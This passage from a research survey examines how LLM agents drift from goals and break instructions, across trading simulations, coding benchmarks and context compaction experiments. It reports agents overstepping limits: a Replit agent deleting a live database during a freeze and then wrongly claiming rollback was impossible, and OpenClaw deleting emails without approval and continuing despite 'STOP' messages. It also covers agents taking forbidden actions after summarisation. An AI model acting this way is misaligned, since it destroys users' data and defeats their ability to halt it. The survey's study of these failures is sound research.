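It fits the missing answer line less well, because padding alone was enough to cause that failure. Several differences between the experiments could account for this. A repeated token may be easier to disregard than pages of prose. The trading goal also bears on every decision, and emails about profits and emissions serve as reminders of it, while nothing in an arithmetic problem is a reminder of the answer format. The experiments also used different models. Distance may matter for a formatting detail and hardly at all for the main goal, but no experiment has tested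 both in the same session.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered, and these breakdowns showed no clear connection with the context window filling up.

### Drift taken up from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading simulation with models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps of pressure from the emails and news articles, all of the models except the older GPT-4o mini stuck to the goal of profit, apart from minor fluctuations.

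The researchers then took the transcript of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted towards low emissions, and had each newer model continue it for ten more steps as though the earlier decisions were its own. The system prompt still set profit as the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure in their own runs, continued towards low emissions. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but had difficulty pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to pursuing profit.

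A further test combined an inherited transcript with a change of goal. The system prompt told the agent to keep emissions low for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini acted as the agent for those steps and the first ten after the switch, then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified profit as the new goal and invested each new budget accordingly, but did not sell the low-emission shares they had inherited.

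Those unsold shares meet most of the criteria for goal neglect. The prompt explicitly required the models to use the total budget, they had recognised the goal this served without being asked, and they had recovered completely in other settings. But recognising the goal is different from stating the requirement to sell. The inherited history also contained dozens of steps in which the agent had kept such shares, so the models may have been continuing that pattern. Most models drifted less when the first phase lasted 16 steps instead of 32, which would be expected whether the drift came from imitating the history or from the length of the context.

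Unclear wording caused some of the failures. An agent that keeps the shares it already holds because it was not told to sell them is not neglecting its goal. GPT-5 mini failed to return fully to the goal when it was not told that the budget included those shares, but consistently returned fully when it was told.

A model's own history can have the same effect as another agent's. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. The researchers could not tell whether the models that kept seeking profit had missed the new instruction or had chosen to continue as before.

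The effect was weaker in a second simulation, in which the agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room and the system prompt told it to put insured patients first. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue leaves fewer choices open than trading shares does. They also mention that the models may have their own preferences about how to rank patients. An agent can also correct a queue in one step by re-sorting it, whereas a trader that has recognised the right goal still has to undo each earlier purchase.

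## Coding agents and rules that go against their habits

A model has habits from its training and also picks up patterns from its context. *ContextCov* (2026), which describes a tool that checks agents' code against project rules, gives an example from the code editor VS Code. The project's instructions allow parentheses around the parameters of a short function only where necessary, so a developer should write "event =>" and not "(event) =>". Plenty of published code includes the parentheses. An agent that adds them may have neglected the rule, or its habit may have outweighed a rule that still had some effect.

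*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested models on 1,012 questions with instructions that go against common training conventions, such as writing code without comments. On the English questions, the best model, o3, scored 75.7%. Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% in the version that reasons before answering and 40.3% in the version that doesn't. The researchers identified the conventions by analysing training data. Running a model without the instruction would show its default behaviour more directly.

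### Withholding the rule

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with a comment reading "@tracked". Without the rule, three Claude models wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so its use can be attributed to the rule. With the rule at the top of a 250-line instruction file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 67.7% of functions.

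An agent could comply with most rules out of habit, even if it ignored them. For example, many agents finish a job with a short summary of their changes. If a project file requires a summary, such an agent will pass the check, but it might have passed without the rule.

For Harness-IF, Huang and colleagues gave nine models coding tasks without the rule being tested. If at least five models behaved the same way, the researchers treated that behaviour as the default and labelled the rule as matching it, opposing it or neither. This produced labels for 287 of the 642 rules in their library. Most of the other labels came from earlier curation, and a few have no known origin. In all, 282 rules are labelled "opposing".

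### Results for twelve models

The main test has 60 coding jobs, such as fixing a bug in a server program or editing a data-processing script, each with several user turns. Each job comes with 25 to 35 rules, spread over the system prompt, tool and skill descriptions, project files and the user's messages. Only 10 to 27 of these rules can be scored per job. Twelve models each did every job three times, and each applicable rule was scored separately in each run, which gave 37,616 clear passes and failures.

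Accuracy is the share of these verdicts that are passes. Huang and colleagues also calculate it for opposing rules alone:

accuracy on opposing rules = opposing rules kept / (opposing rules kept + opposing rules broken)

The table shows seven of the twelve models, with gaps calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | All rules | Opposing rules | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
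| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

Accuracy across the twelve models ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% on all rules and from 66.1% to 78.6% on opposing rules. Every model did worse on opposing rules than on all rules, by 5.8 points on average. This understates the difference between opposing rules and the rest, because opposing rules supply 52% of the verdicts and so lower the score for all rules. Accuracy was about 12 points lower on opposing rules than on the remaining rules, roughly 72% against 84%.

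The scores are not very reliable. A judge model, GPT-5.2, was involved in 86.8% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 mark a sample of 200 again, both judges gave a usable verdict on 116 and agreed on only 62.1% of those. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.163. Seed 2.0 Pro's pass rate in this small sample differed by 40 points between the judges. Across three attempts at the same job, a model's best and worst accuracy also differed by 15.6 points on average, more than the 13.7 points between the top and bottom models overall.

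The gap between all rules and opposing rules is more robust. Programs alone produced 5,013 of the verdicts, and on these the gap was positive for every model and averaged 13.1 points. This average is larger than the gap for the whole test partly because the mix of rules is different, so it isn't a better estimate of that gap. But because the gap appears in verdicts made without the judge model, the judge model did not create it.

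### When habit looks like forgetting

The gap does not show that habits interfere with instructions. Suppose a model acts on any given rule with probability f and otherwise does what it would have done without the rule. If that default happens to satisfy the rule with probability d, then

compliance = f + (1 − f) × d

For a rule that the default always breaks, d is 0 and compliance equals f. Take f = 0.72, about the average score on opposing rules. If defaults satisfied the other rules 43% of the time, compliance with those would be 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.43, or about 84%, which is the observed figure. A model that was equally likely to act on every rule could therefore produce the whole gap, because its defaults would satisfy some of the other rules by coincidence. A strong habit may also reduce f for the rules it opposes, but the benchmark can't separate that effect from coincidence.

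As in the letter task, neglect of a rule is visible only when the agent's default behavior would break it, but in those cases a strong habit can produce the same behavior. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, two agents created an extra documentation file that a rule explicitly forbade. The job lent itself to explanation, so a habit of documenting work could have been enough to cause this, but so could losing track of the rule.

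About a third of the functions lacked McMillan's marker comment, and this omission is a better candidate for neglect. The agent could add the one-line comment without changing its usual code, and writing such a simple comment was unlikely to be beyond its ability.

Harness-IF provides no evidence of a load effect, because Huang and colleagues did not test the same job with different numbers of rules. The failures might have been just as common with fewer rules. They also did not ask the models to state the rules they broke. A test for neglect could run the same job without a rule that goes against the model's habits, with only that rule, and with that rule among 30 others.

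Habit also complicates findings from real projects. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared instructions in public projects with the changes agents later made. The instruction files contained about 24 instructions each. Of the 2,053 instructions the researchers could check, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit (a saved set of changes) and 37.3% in none.

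This resembles the all-or-nothing pattern of neglect in people, but the agents' habits could also explain it. An agent will always appear to follow an instruction that matches its default behavior, and it may never follow one that goes against that behavior. The study could not determine which instructions matched the defaults because it could not rerun the real work without the instructions.

Small samples also exaggerate the split, because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit and could only score 0% or 100%. But 86.2% of instructions with at least five relevant commits were also at one extreme or the other. Faulty checking scripts may account for some of the zeros. Only 71.3% of a sample of the scripts worked correctly, and the most common fault was treating an example in the instruction, such as a particular filename, as a literal requirement.

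### Requirements and prohibitions

In Harness-IF, agents broke requirements in 23.8% of verdicts and prohibitions in 20.8%. Requirements here include minimums, and prohibitions include upper limits. Although the rates are similar, requirements produced 77.1% of all failures, because there were far more of them to break:

- Requirements had 27,306 verdicts, and 23.8% of those is about 6,500 failures.
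- Prohibitions had 8,443 verdicts, and 20.8% of those is about 1,760 failures.

Most failures in a log will therefore be omissions, even if the agents are nearly as likely to break a given prohibition as to skip a given required action. These rates are averages over whole runs, so they neither support nor contradict Gamage's finding that agents follow prohibitions less reliably as context accumulates.

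The two groups also contain different rules. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) worded a single marker-comment rule as both a demand and a prohibition. Claude Sonnet 5 complied with the demand 71.6% of the time but with the prohibition only 17.3%, while Claude Opus 5 showed no significant difference. The prohibition, "never add or modify a function without the comment", still requires the agent to add something, so the result is about wording and gives little evidence about whether agents find it harder to act or to refrain.

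### The hardest kinds of rule

Rules on the form of the agent's output, such as the language of its final reply, were the hardest. Agents followed 70.9% of them, and 11 of the 12 models scored lowest on this kind of rule. Workflow rules, such as running a check after making a change, came next at 76.0%. Together these two kinds accounted for more than half of all failures. Agents did best on numerical limits, at 82.6%, and rules on code style, conditions and tool use fell in between.

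One agent broke a rule about the language of its reply by copying the language and formatting of the project's files. This kind of failure may have little to do with training. An agent run without the rule in the same project still reads those files, so its "default" behavior includes imitation of what it has just read.

Agents also followed firmly worded rules less often than mild ones, keeping 76.0% of demands and bans but 90.6% of preferences. Huang and colleagues point out that preferences can match what a model already does, whereas commands often require it to do something different, which may explain much of the gap.

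Rules in the user's own messages scored lowest of any source, at 54.5%. All of them went against the agents' default behavior, so comparing them with other sources is unfair, but their score is also well below the average of about 72% for all rules of that kind. The rules differed between sources, so the low score isn't evidence that agents give the user's instructions less weight. Deliberate conflicts between sources are a better test of that.

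### When two sources disagree

In a separate pilot, Huang and colleagues wrote four pairs of contradictory style rules and put the two rules of each pair in different sources. They also ran each pair with the positions swapped, so that an easier rule would not favour one source. Nine older models did 916 runs, and a program determined which rule the model had followed. On a scale where 1 is the highest rank and 5 the lowest, the system prompt, the project file and the user's message tied at 2.22, followed by tool descriptions at 3.78 and skill descriptions at 4.56.

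The latest instruction evidently doesn't always take priority, since the user's message came last in the context and only tied for first. But this ranking is an average over four conflicts, and only six of the nine models individually produced the same order. Rules that lose conflicts are also not necessarily easy to overlook. In the main test, where the rules did not compete in this way, agents followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts.

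*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no such tie. It tested eight models on 32 conflicts. Depending on the model, the system prompt was followed over the project file in 61% to 94% of cases, and the user's request was followed over the project file in 67% to 96%. When the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the user 40% to 64% of the time. The models and conflicts differed from those in the pilot, and a judge model decided which instruction had been followed, so it is unclear why the project file was followed so much less often.

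Contradicting a rule may also have no visible effect. McMillan added a second file that told the agent not to put such comments inside functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still added the marker to 64.1% of functions, compared with 63.7% when the second file did not contradict the rule. The reason given for the marker rule was that an audit system needed the comment, while the only reason given for the opposing rule was tidiness. This might explain why the opposing rule had so little effect.

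Existing code can contradict a rule. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), code already violated almost one in five of the architecture rules in agents' instruction files on the day the rules were written. In the trading simulations, agents continued the pattern of earlier decisions, which might suggest that an agent would copy the code and ignore the rule.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found the opposite. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Each convention was in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so a general preference for one of them can't explain the result.

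Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies and still mostly followed the file. It had noticed the project's conventions but followed an explicit instruction instead, which a reviewer who saw only the mismatched code might mistake for an oversight. Adding one sentence that told the agents to prefer existing code when it disagreed with the documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

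Some rules conflict with the entire task. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, asked four agents to fix bugs in open-source projects, some of which ban contributions written by AI. On their own, the agents rarely opened the files that contained such rules, so many of their violations were not neglect. But when the researchers quoted the ban in the agents' instructions, three of the four still never refused the work, and GPT-5.5 refused in only 3 of 30 runs. Quoting a rule that required agents to disclose AI help raised the disclosure rate of three of the four to between 60% and 77%.

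After an agent had broken the ban, Yang and colleagues told it which clause it had violated and asked it to correct its submission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. Since the agents had just been reminded of the rule, forgetting is a poor explanation for their failure to refuse. A more likely cause is a habit of delivering finished work, or the user's original request for a fix.

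## Coding agents as constraints accumulate over several turns

People rarely give a coding agent all their rules at the start. They ask for a first version, try it, and then add features and change their minds. In *MTAC-IFBench*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle this in 100 software projects, such as websites and data analyses. Each project takes five to ten turns. A turn is a user's message and all the work the agent does in response.

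The researchers started with requests for complete programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro split each request into a sequence of turns, starting with a bare skeleton and adding a few features per turn. Seed 2.0 Pro then added rules. It put up to eight in the project file, where they never change, and up to two new or replacement rules in each user message. Every rule applies until the user replaces it.

### How the rules build up

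Suppose a project file contains four rules modelled on the paper's examples: save files as UTF-8, write function names in snake case (like_this), back up a file before modifying it, and write a plan to task_plan.md before every code change.

| Turn | User's request | Change to the rules | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build a basic page for a to-do list | Indent code by four spaces | 5 |
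| 2 | Let people add tasks | Write all comments in Chinese | 6 |
| 3 | Add due dates | Put exactly four comment lines in every code file | 7 |
| 4 | Add a search box | Indent code by two spaces instead of four | 7 |

There are only eight different rules here, but the benchmark checks every current rule after every turn, for a total of 25 checks. Its average of 91 constraints per project is counted the same way. About 13 rules apply in any one turn.

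Wen and colleagues calculate per-rule compliance and full compliance separately for each turn. Scripts check the rules that need only counting or searching. A judge agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro checks the rest by reading the record of what the coding agent did and inspecting the project. On a sample of 400 verdicts, both methods agreed with human markers about 92% of the time.

### Results turn by turn

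All 11 models worked in Claude Code. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Per-rule, turns 1–2 | Per-rule, turns 5–6 | Per-rule, turns 9–10 | Per-rule, all turns | Full, turns 1–2 | Full, turns 5–6 | Full, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 77.9% | 76.1% | 80.4% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 78.6% | 19.0% | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 81.3% | 74.7% | 72.2% | 76.5% | 19.7% | 2.6% | 8.9% |
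| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6% | 72.7% | 67.7% | 74.7% | 14.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 67.7% | 58.2% | 71.0% | 28.1% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 73.3% | 67.2% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 6.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 62.5% | 49.7% | 64.7% | 4.5% | 0% | 1.9% |

The best model, GLM-5.2, broke about 20% of the rules. Several of the researchers work for its developer, Zhipu, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is small. Nine of the 11 models kept every rule in fewer than 10% of turns.

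Per-rule compliance fell in every model between the first two turns and the last two, by 6 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 23 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini began with the highest full compliance of any model, but never kept every rule after turn 6. Stronger models mostly declined less, although Qwen3.6 Plus ranked eighth overall and lost only 8 points.

Only the longer projects have a ninth turn, so the last column of per-rule scores covers different work from the first column. Judging by the published percentages, about 43 of the 704 turns were ninth or tenth turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 each followed every rule in about one of these turns, and the other models did so in none.

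Much of the fall in full compliance comes from the growing number of rules. If ten rules applied early in a project and 16 applied late, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed each one independently at its early rate of 82.4%, full compliance would fall from 14% to 4.5%. The drop to 76.2% per rule would lower it further, to 1.3%.

Marking errors also strongly affect this measure, because one wrong verdict can fail a whole turn. If the checks wrongly failed 4% of the rules an agent had followed, an agent that followed all 13 would pass only 59% of the time. True full compliance may therefore be noticeably higher than the table shows, but it would still be low.

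None of the models comes from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.6 is well behind the leading models of late 2026. The scores are a better guide to how agents break rules over several turns than to how often the best current agents do so.

### Working software with broken rules

Claude Opus 4.6 delivered a running program in 98 of the 100 projects, and the finished programs had 90.2% of the required features. Someone trying them out would have little reason to suspect that the agent had broken more than a fifth of its rules, because an agent can produce a program that works perfectly without ever writing a plan or backing up a file.

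| Model | Features working | Rules kept | Projects with every feature | Turns with every rule kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 78.6% | 37% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 83.0% | 76.5% | 29% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2% | 74.7% | 26% | 6.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.2% | 73.2% | 29% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.5% | 71.0% | 14% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 66.5% | 68.8% | 9% | 2.0% |

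Wen and colleagues conclude that satisfying all the rules is harder for agents than satisfying all the functional requirements. This is true of every model in the table, but it doesn't mean that a single rule is much harder to satisfy than a single functional requirement. Kimi K2.6 satisfied almost the same share of each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus satisfied a larger share of the rules than of the functional requirements.

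The difference comes partly from how the failures are spread. Of Kimi K2.6's projects, 29% were complete, but with about 16 features to check in each project, only about 1% would be complete if the missing features were scattered at random. The judge agent fails any feature that a user can't reach because another one is broken, so one fault can fail many features in one project while other projects remain complete. Broken rules are spread more evenly, and few turns have none.

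### The rules that held and the rules that failed

Agents almost always followed rules about file encoding and location. They did much worse on rules about coordinating several steps, naming things consistently, keeping to one programming style throughout a project, and matching exact quantities. Wen and colleagues think agents lose context and fail to keep track of the whole project.

Agents may follow the easy rules partly because they would do so by default. The paper's example of an encoding rule requires UTF-8, which most programming tools produce anyway. The researchers told Seed 2.0 Pro to choose rules that an agent would probably break if nobody stated them, but they did not check this by running the projects without the rules.

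The hard rules also give an agent more chances to fail. If a rule says every function name must be in snake case, one wrong name breaks it. An agent that gets 1% of names wrong has about a 90% chance of passing on a project with ten functions and about a 60% chance on a project with 50. Another of the paper's examples tells the agent to run independent tool calls in parallel "as much as possible". The judge agent is told to be as strict as it can, so one missed opportunity could fail that rule.

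### Project files, user messages and replaced rules

Compliance with rules in the project file declined much less over the turns than compliance with rules in the user's messages. The comparison is not quite fair, because the project file's rules are all there from the start and never change, and because the two sources contain different rules.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem. For 30 of the projects, Wen and colleagues moved the project file's rules, unchanged, into either the system prompt or the user's first message. Models typically followed the rules best when they were in the project file, and about equally well in the other two positions. The researchers recommend keeping important rules in the project file, though they did not establish why it helps. One possible reason is that the agent can reopen the file at any time, whereas compaction may drop the wording of an early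 message.

*OctoBench*, the test in which user requests usually prevailed over conflicting project files, offers some support. Where nothing conflicted, Ding and colleagues found that agents running in a program called Kilo satisfied 91% to 99% of the checks drawn from project files, depending on the model, and 71% to 87% of those drawn from user messages. The checks on user messages may be harder because they include whether the agent completed the task. But an agent can evidently give priority to the user in a direct conflict and still follow the project file more reliably when there is no conflict.

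Rules that replaced earlier ones were harder to follow than newly added rules. Wen and colleagues suggest that the old rule interferes with the new one, much as people in Bhandari and Duncan's experiments confused two symbols. But a replacement can also mean more work. When the user in the invented project switches to two-space indentation, the agent already has three turns' worth of code with four-space indentation, and the instruction doesn't say whether to convert it. An agent that applies the new rule only to new code may fail the check even though it remembered the rule.

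### Claude Code and OpenCode

Compliance also depends on the program that runs the model. Wen and colleagues repeated the test with eight of the models in OpenCode, and most did worse. GLM-5.2's per-rule compliance dropped from 80.4% to 76.8%, and its full compliance from 12.7% to 6.7%. Seed 2.0 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B, however, had slightly higher per-rule compliance.

Compliance also declined more slowly in OpenCode, which the researchers attribute to how it manages context. Their figures only partly support this. Six of the eight models lost fewer points between the first two turns and the last two in OpenCode than in Claude Code, but six of the eight also finished lower in OpenCode, so the slower decline mostly reflects a worse start. Qwen3.5-27B is the clearest case of a real benefit, as it started 2 points lower in OpenCode and finished 9 points higher.

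Ding and colleagues found larger differences between programs. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check on 40% of tasks in Droid, 28% in Claude Code and 20% in Kilo. But the mix of tasks varied between programs. For example, only the Claude Code tasks tested skill descriptions, which were among the hardest sources of instructions to follow. The comparison on identical projects is therefore more informative, even though its differences are smaller.

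### Why compliance falls

Neglect could explain the fall in per-rule compliance, but so could the growth of the project. More functions and files mean more places to break a rule. Old mistakes can also count repeatedly, because the scripts run on the whole project after each turn. If the agent gives a function the wrong kind of name in turn 2 and never corrects it, the naming rule can fail in every later turn, even if the agent names everything correctly from then on.

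The share of rules that come from user messages also grows, and agents follow these rules less reliably in later turns, so average compliance would fall even if compliance with the project file held steady.

Compliance also declined in the conversations that Canaverde and colleagues tested, where each reply was judged separately and there was no project to accumulate faults, so growing code can't be the only cause in language models generally. To find out how much of the decline in coding comes from the project, an experimenter could stop an agent after turn 6 and have new agents do turn 7. One would get the project as it stands and another a corrected copy, both with a list of the current rules. If the agent with the corrected copy did much better, inherited faults would be an important cause. If both did well and the original agent did badly, the long session would be the more likely cause.

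*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison, but with requirements on what the software does instead of rules on how the agent works. The benchmark has 26 tasks of five to 15 rounds. After each round, tests check the new requirements and all earlier ones still in force. In one condition, an agent builds on its own code and gets four attempts at the whole task. In the other, it gets one attempt at a single round, starting from a correct reference solution to the earlier rounds.

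Averaged over 13 models, the pass rate for agents using their own code was 46.7% in round 1, 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10. When agents started from the reference solution instead, it stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8. Later rounds were therefore not much harder for agents that started with correct code. Shen and colleagues conclude that the agents' accumulated work causes much of the decline.

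The scoring makes that conclusion less secure. When an agent fails a round, its attempt ends and it scores zero for every later round, so its pass rate can only fall as a task goes on, even if its own code does no harm. Between rounds 3 and 5 the rate fell from 26.9% to 21.3%, which means about 79% of the cases that passed round 3 also passed the next two rounds. That is roughly 89% per round, well above the 52% to 57% for agents starting from the reference solution. But the cases that got this far are mostly stronger models on easier tasks, with several attempts each, so the difference doesn't show that an agent's own code is an advantage. A sound comparison would take only the cases that reached a given round and test the same model starting from its own code and from the reference solution.

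The benchmark supports two of the findings on rules. Agents passed 43.2% of the early rounds that extended the software, 31.9% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier requirement. Replacing a requirement is evidently harder than adding one. Agents also scored more than twice as high on tasks that kept the lasting requirements in project documents, although there were only four such tasks. Of the models newer than those in *MTAC-IFBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 54.0% of the credit when working from its own code and GPT-5.5 earned 52.4%.

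### Many sources in one request

An agent can face a heavy instruction load in a single turn. In 2025, *AGENTIF* gave models the long instructions of real agents and scored a single reply. No model followed more than 59.8% of the individual rules, or followed every rule in more than 27.2% of cases. When the instructions exceeded 6,000 words, full compliance was close to zero for every model.

Models had particular trouble with rules that applied only under some condition, and none followed more than 41.5% of them. *AGENTIF* tested whether the conditions caused the failures by taking conditional rules that four models had broken and rewriting them to apply always. In over 30% of cases the model then complied, which suggests that it could follow the rule but had misjudged whether it applied. People who neglect the sign in letter monitoring may fail in a similar way.

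*OctoBench*, from January 2026, moved closer to real coding work. Nearly all of its 217 tasks consist of one user request, but each task has an average of 33 checks. These come from up to seven sources, including reminders that the agent program inserts hidden from the user and files that record earlier work. The eight models passed 79.8% to 85.6% of the checks, and passed all of them on 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures.

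The number of rules is a poor way to compare load across benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 86% of the checks in *OctoBench* with about 33 per task, whereas the newer Claude Opus 4.6 followed 79% of the rules in *MTAC-IFBench* with about 13 per turn. *OctoBench* derived its checks from the instructions and from 16 runs of a capable agent on each task, and many cover things a competent agent would do anyway, such as passing valid arguments to a tool. For the same reason, the higher scores since 2025 don't measure progress.

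Ding and colleagues also took tasks on which four models had failed some checks, added the failed checks to the user's request as explicit rules, and had the models try again. Full compliance rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, but every model still broke at least one rule on more than half the tasks.

The failure rate on individual checks changed less. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 11.0% to 9.4%, a reduction of about 15%. MiniMax-M2.1 improved most, from 14.1% to 8.5%. If the agents had merely lost track of the rules, restating them in the request should have fixed most of the failures. The repeat runs may have introduced new failures that offset some of the fixes, but many of the remaining failures were probably due to inability, habit or mistaken checks.

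## Whether the agent still knows the rule it breaks

Asking an agent to state a rule when it breaks it is a more direct way to test whether it has lost track of the rule, but most benchmarks don't do this. Users do ask after something has gone wrong, but the agent's answers are hard to interpret, as two well-known incidents show.

### Two agents that admitted breaking a rule

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and that it had violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

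The published accounts don't establish whether those instructions were in the agent's context when it deleted the data. Lemkin's question, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, already mentioned the freeze: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" But SFist (2025) reports that the agent also cited a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", which isn't in that question. The agent probably found the directive in its context or in a project file. That would show it could read the directive afterwards, but not that it had read it before acting.

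The second incident, in February 2026, became a talking point at a large technology conference (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent then deleted or archived hundreds of emails. Yue's explanation was that during compaction "it lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If so, the agent no longer had the instruction, so this was not goal neglect.

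Some of what happened remains unexplained. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. Willison's page describes a screenshot in which she writes "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" while the agent keeps issuing commands. The loss of her first instruction doesn't explain why these later ones had no effect. They may not have reached the model in time, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

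Yue later reminded the agent that she had told it not to act without her approval and asked whether it remembered. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

That reply is weak evidence that the agent remembered the rule. Yue's question contained the rule, so an agent with no other trace of it could have answered the same way. A model generates its explanation after the action, from whatever is then in its context, and the explanation may not match what caused the action. "Panicked" is how a person might explain such a mistake. The Replit agent was also wrong about something much easier to check when it told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. He then recovered the data.

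Models can also be wrong when they state, before acting, which rules they will follow. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4.1 stated that it would always refuse requests for help with burglary, then advised a user who wanted to convince a neighbour that part of the neighbour's yard belonged to the user. This example counts as a violation only if taking a neighbour's land in this way is treated as burglary. Cases in which a model said it would always refuse and then did not made up 82% of the violations in the study.

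### Rules that disappear from the summary

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created Yue's incident with an agent running gpt-oss-120b. The agent had to review an inbox and suggest deletions, under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". When the session passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it, and a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to resume. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. In 30 of them, it deleted emails without approval afterwards, and in 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the rule.

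The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the message telling the agent to continue, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent tests.

Wang and colleagues then restated the rule in the first message after the summary. Deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, and a lost instruction can't explain those 13. They could be neglect, or the agent may have taken the request to continue as the go-ahead that the user had told it to wait for. In the published example, the summary had also recast the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, which gave the agent a plan that conflicted with the rule.

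*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, each with one rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full session was in its context. After the session was summarised, models broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Judge models checked 81 of the summarised runs and found the rule in 18 of the summaries. The agent never broke the rule in those 18 runs, but broke it in 40% of the other 63.

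Summarising also shortens and rewrites the context, so Chen edited the summaries to isolate the effect of the missing rule. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same pattern in a similar comparison. The table shows how often agents took the forbidden action.

| Experiment | Rule in the summary | Rule missing |
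|---|---|---|
| Inbox, Wang and colleagues | 8% | 37% |
| Summarised runs that judges checked, Chen | 0% | 40% |
| Edited summaries for GLM-5.1, Chen | 0% | 60% |
| *The Missing Boundary* | 0% | 87% |

The agents in the inbox test and in Chen's tasks had only one prohibition to follow, and in Chen's tasks the user's final request directly conflicted with it. That is a very light instruction load, so the low rates in the middle column are consistent with the frequent failures of coding agents that have a dozen or more rules.

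A model's habits also affect which rules it breaks. Summarising raised violations of Chen's five company policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. A model has no reason to follow these policies unless someone states them. Violations of four safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because models often refuse requests to break these norms anyway.

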